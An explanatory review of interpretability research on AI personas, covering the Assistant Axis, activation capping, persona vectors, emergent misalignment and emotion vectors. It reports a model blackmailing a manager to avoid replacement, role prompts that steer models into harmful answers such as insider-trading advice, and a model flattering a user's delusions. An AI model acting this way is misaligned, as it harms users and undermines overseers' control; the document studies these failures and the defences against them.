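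In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to find where the Assistant lies among the other characters a model can play. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, including a reviewer, a pirate and a ghost. In each role, each model answered 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, under five versions of the instructions. They used another model to identify which of the 1,200 answers per role were in character. For each model playing the roles, they then averaged that model's middle-layer activations over the in-character answers, so each role became a point in its activation space.

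They then looked for the direction along which the roles differ most. It ordered the roles in nearly the same way in all three models, with bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters towards one end and consultants, reviewers and analysts towards the other. When the models answered as themselves, their average activation was almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between two averages:

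$$
v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}},
$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles it fully played. The further a reply's activations lie along $v$, the more Assistant-like the reply should be.

Pushing the activations along this axis changes how the model identifies itself. If the instructions tell Qwen to act as a debugger and someone asks its name, it normally replies that it is Qwen, a language model. When Lu and colleagues pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience.

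The axis also has an effect in base models. Lu and colleagues took it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of the base versions, and prompted them with "My job is to". More of the continuations then described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and fewer mentioned a religious purpose. Post-training seems to have started from a type of helpful person the base model could already generate and added other features, such as being an AI. Both accounts predict this because they assume that a base model can generate many characters.

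### Conversations that move the Assistant

To find out when models leave the Assistant's end of the axis, Lu and colleagues had other models, such as GPT-5, play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models being tested stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when the user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

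In one conversation, a user insisted that Qwen was doing more than matching patterns, and later mentioned that their family was worried about them. By then Qwen had drifted far along the axis, and it called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind.

Models can also drift back to the Assistant persona. In another conversation, the user's first message cast Qwen as an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen gave unethical advice. Several ordinary requests for explanations then brought its activations back into the Assistant's range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns.

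Lu and colleagues found that the meaning of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position.

That may be right, but their analysis doesn't establish it. A message about code identifies the conversation as a coding one, and nearly all replies in coding conversations are Assistant-like anyway. The regressions also didn't include the model's previous position. Earlier replies evidently matter, because Beckmann and Butlin changed who Qwen said it was by editing only the stored vectors of its own earlier words.

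The drift favours the simulator account, which predicts that a model will write as a different kind of speaker after a painful confession than after a request for a checklist. Qwen's return to the Assistant fits the persona account, but it is weak evidence, because a model that was only continuing the text would also write as an assistant after a request for an explanation.

### Keeping the model in range

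Lu and colleagues also prevented the drift, with a method they call activation capping. At a chosen layer, it replaces each activation $h$ as follows:

$$
h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0).
$$

Here $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's position along it, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5, an activation at 8 stays as it is, because the smaller of $8 - 5$ and 0 is 0. For an activation at 2, the formula adds $3v$, which moves it up to 5.

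They tested capping on prompts that give the model a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. The models did about as well as before on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. With capping, Qwen also stopped encouraging the user who thought they had discovered a new kind of mind.

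This favours the persona account, because keeping the model close to one character reduced many unrelated kinds of harm. But around 40% of the harmful answers remained, and distance from the Assistant doesn't determine what a character is like. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, but the demon was more often harmful.

### One vector for a trait

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a similar subtraction for individual traits, mainly evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). Given a trait's name and description, an automated procedure writes one set of prompts that bring out the trait and another that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's activations in the two sets of replies. When researchers added the "evil" vector to a model's activations, the model began to talk about unethical acts.

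A persona vector's activation just before a reply indicates whether the reply will show the trait. The vector can also help predict how a set of training examples will change a model before anyone trains on them. Anthropic tested this on a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the conversations that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector became the most sycophantic. Some of these conversations, such as requests for romantic role play, seemed harmless when human readers and a model checked them.

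The same study found a way to train a model on bad examples without it acquiring the trait they showed. The researchers added the "evil" vector to the activations during training and removed it afterwards. The vector already supplied the shift needed to fit the examples, so training put less pressure on the weights to produce it. The model lost little or no ability, whereas subtracting the vector after ordinary training made it less capable.

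Persona vectors help explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model harmful in general. According to Beckmann and Butlin's summary of the original study, GPT-4o trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code gave misaligned answers to half of the test questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. In a later experiment, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. When the model was then asked whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler.

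So little training can hardly have taught the model new opinions about dinner guests. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a common method of fine-tuning can add the same vector to the residual stream at every token position $t$:

$$
h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha v,
$$

where $v$ is the direction for a trait and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift. A change like this affects every conversation at once, whatever the conversation is about, and the model doesn't have to store it in the cache or infer it from the text. Other evidence fits this explanation. Models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on examples about extreme sports moved in closely related directions. In GPT-4o, Marks and colleagues report, the feature that most strongly controlled the misalignment was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

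Both the persona account and the simulator account predict that the harm will spread. The simulator account can attribute the spread to training examples that changed the model's estimate of which character is speaking. The persona account is more useful for explaining why the trait later appears in conversations where nothing suggests a malicious speaker.

### Heads, anthrax and arithmetic

A trait that training has put in the weights may show up even when the Assistant isn't speaking. This probably explains why, in the coin-flip experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message so that the coin nearly always gave the Assistant the task it preferred. Marks and colleagues found something similar when they gave Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document with instructions for making anthrax. The text wasn't formatted as a conversation, so a pure text predictor should have written the next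 step, but Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time.

Like the coin flip, this counts against a strict simulator account. Its defenders could reply that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes, but they would then be accepting most of the persona account, namely that one trained character's traits help explain all of the model's text.

Claude Haiku 4.5's contradictory answers about whether 3 + 5 = 8 don't clearly favour either account. The model had worked out the fact, but its habit of answering "no" to such questions seems to have led it to contradict that fact a few words later. A persona can be stable, in that it has the same habits everywhere, and still be inconsistent within a single reply.

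### Feelings at the point of use

A character's emotions change during a conversation, so they are more like facts about a situation than traits such as patience or honesty are. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents a character's emotions continuously. They had it write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions.

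The resulting vectors affect behaviour. In one test, an AI is about to be replaced and could blackmail the manager responsible. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs, and in 72% when the researchers added a little of the "desperate" vector.

But the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current words. For prompts where a suitable reply would differ in tone from the user's message, the emotions measured at the end of the message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those measured at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The emotions at the colon predicted those in the reply well, with a correlation of 0.87.

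Sofroniew and colleagues also tested texts in which two people feel different emotions. When the text mentioned one of them again, the model's early layers showed little of that person's emotion, but it reappeared in the later layers. The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion when their name comes up, much as it retrieves the contents of a box when a question mentions the box.

Some emotional context carries over from one sentence to the next. When the model reads a sentence about an anniversary party, the "happy" vector is weaker in the later layers if the user has just said that their marriage has been hard lately rather than good. The difference is largest near the start of the sentence and then fades to a low level.

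Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state by training a probe on dialogues in which a character has an emotion but may hide it or talk about something else. The probe identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue (chance is 7%). But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most strongly had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. They conclude that if the model keeps such a state, it may be in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or in the cache, where attention can retrieve it when needed.

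They also found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and a separate set for the other speaker's. Each set was nearly the same whether the speakers were a user and the Assistant or two people with generic names. This slightly favours the simulator account, because the model seems to handle the Assistant's emotions as it would any character's. The researchers can't rule out that they missed a representation specific to the Assistant.

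Post-training, by contrast, had a lasting effect on the Assistant's emotional tendencies. It made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active before a reply, and "playful" and "exuberant" less active. The changes were similar for neutral and upsetting questions, with a correlation of 0.90. So the Assistant has a fairly stable temperament, although its emotion at any moment depends on the text.

### A patient who recovers too soon

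Developers also use models to play people, such as students for a tutoring program to practise on. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how well three small models kept to an assigned character over 10 to 60 turns. In a typical failure, a model playing a depressed patient became cheerful after a few kind words from the therapist.

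They had a larger model judge three kinds of consistency. The results for Llama 8B were:

| Role | Lines that fit the assigned character | Lines that contradict no earlier line | Answers about the character that stay correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 82% | 80% | 87% |
| Patient | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| Chat partner | 62% | 99% | 75% |

The chat partner almost never contradicted itself, but more than a third of its lines didn't fit the character it was supposed to play. Its lines had surface coherence, but they portrayed a somewhat different person. Checking only for contradictions within a conversation would have missed this.

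Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama 8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each line that fitted the character. Its score on this measure rose by 58.5% as the chat partner, 37.6% as the patient and 20.6% as the student, and stayed high in longer conversations. People who read ten of the new conversations also found them more consistent. The researchers acknowledge that the measure counts any departure from the original description as an error, although a real patient may improve during therapy.

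This training seems to have worked better than the attempt to make a model stick to a secret number, which still left its answers contradicting one another. One reason may be that the character's description stays in the prompt, where the model can consult it at every turn, while the secret number wasn't written anywhere.

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful makes them more likely to portray cheerful characters. If so, the patient's sudden recovery supports the persona account, because the Assistant's traits would be affecting how the model plays the patient.

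### What the model adds to a role

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the assigned character's influence on a model's choices from the model's own tendencies. They stopped 40 stories a little over halfway through, had models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 play the main characters, and let the plot develop from there. At each important decision, they also had the model choose again with only the character's name, location and factual memories, and without the character's traits, relationships and goals. A judge model rated how forceful each action was on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line, for example by threatening someone or stealing.

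In interviews during the stories, the characters' answers averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 for agreement with their descriptions, and most showed no decline. But at about three quarters of the decisions, the model did something the character would accept even without the description. At fewer than one in five decisions, the description changed how forceful the action was in a way that suited the character.

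A model that could describe its character well did not necessarily act like that character. One character, Isolde, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and the model playing her said so in every interview. But at a point where her description called for force, the model backed down, as it did without the description. Across all the characters, there was almost no correlation between how well the model explained a character's traits and how much the character description changed its choices.

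Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go, but their figures support a weaker version of this claim. Without the character description, the model acted less forcefully than the character called for in one decision in six, and more forcefully in one in ten. When the description called for crossing a line, the model did so 80% of the time with the description and 66% without it.

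The stories tended to stall. Only 7 of the 240 continuations ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 authors had resolved the central conflict. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models that played the characters, but another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, may have contributed, because it ran the world in every continuation and decided what each action led to. This affects the comparison of individual decisions less, because the situation was the same with and without the description.

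On a strict simulator account, the model should play a ruthless character as ruthlessly as the text implies. The model's defaults persist under an assigned role, which favours the persona account, or the related view that one character is acting the part of another. The simulator account better explains the 80% figure, since the models usually did play people who cross lines.

### Traits, facts and unstated choices

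A persona can therefore be stable while the model keeps no running record of the situation, because the two depend on different things:

| | Where the model gets it | If someone reruns the next reply |
|---|---|---|
| A trait, such as patience | mostly from the weights | it usually shows again |
| A fact, such as where Anna's letter is | from the earlier text, through the cache | the answer is usually the same |
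| An unstated choice, such as a secret number | from nowhere, until the model writes one down | the number may change |

Training can put a trait in the weights because the trait is useful in many conversations, but it can't do this for the letter's location, which differs from one story to the next.

An assigned role is more like a fact than a trait because the model reads it in the prompt. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that such roles are shallow. When models convincingly played historical figures, the statements they represented as true mostly stayed the same, whereas emergent misalignment changed those representations more broadly. An assistant told to play the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed deeper into the role does not.

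The division between traits and facts isn't clean, because the conversation affects how strongly a trait shows. Qwen had the same weights when it helped with code and when it praised the pioneer of a new kind of mind. Training seems to stabilize the character a model starts from and tends to return to, but how much of that character appears in a given reply still depends on what the model retrieves from the conversation.
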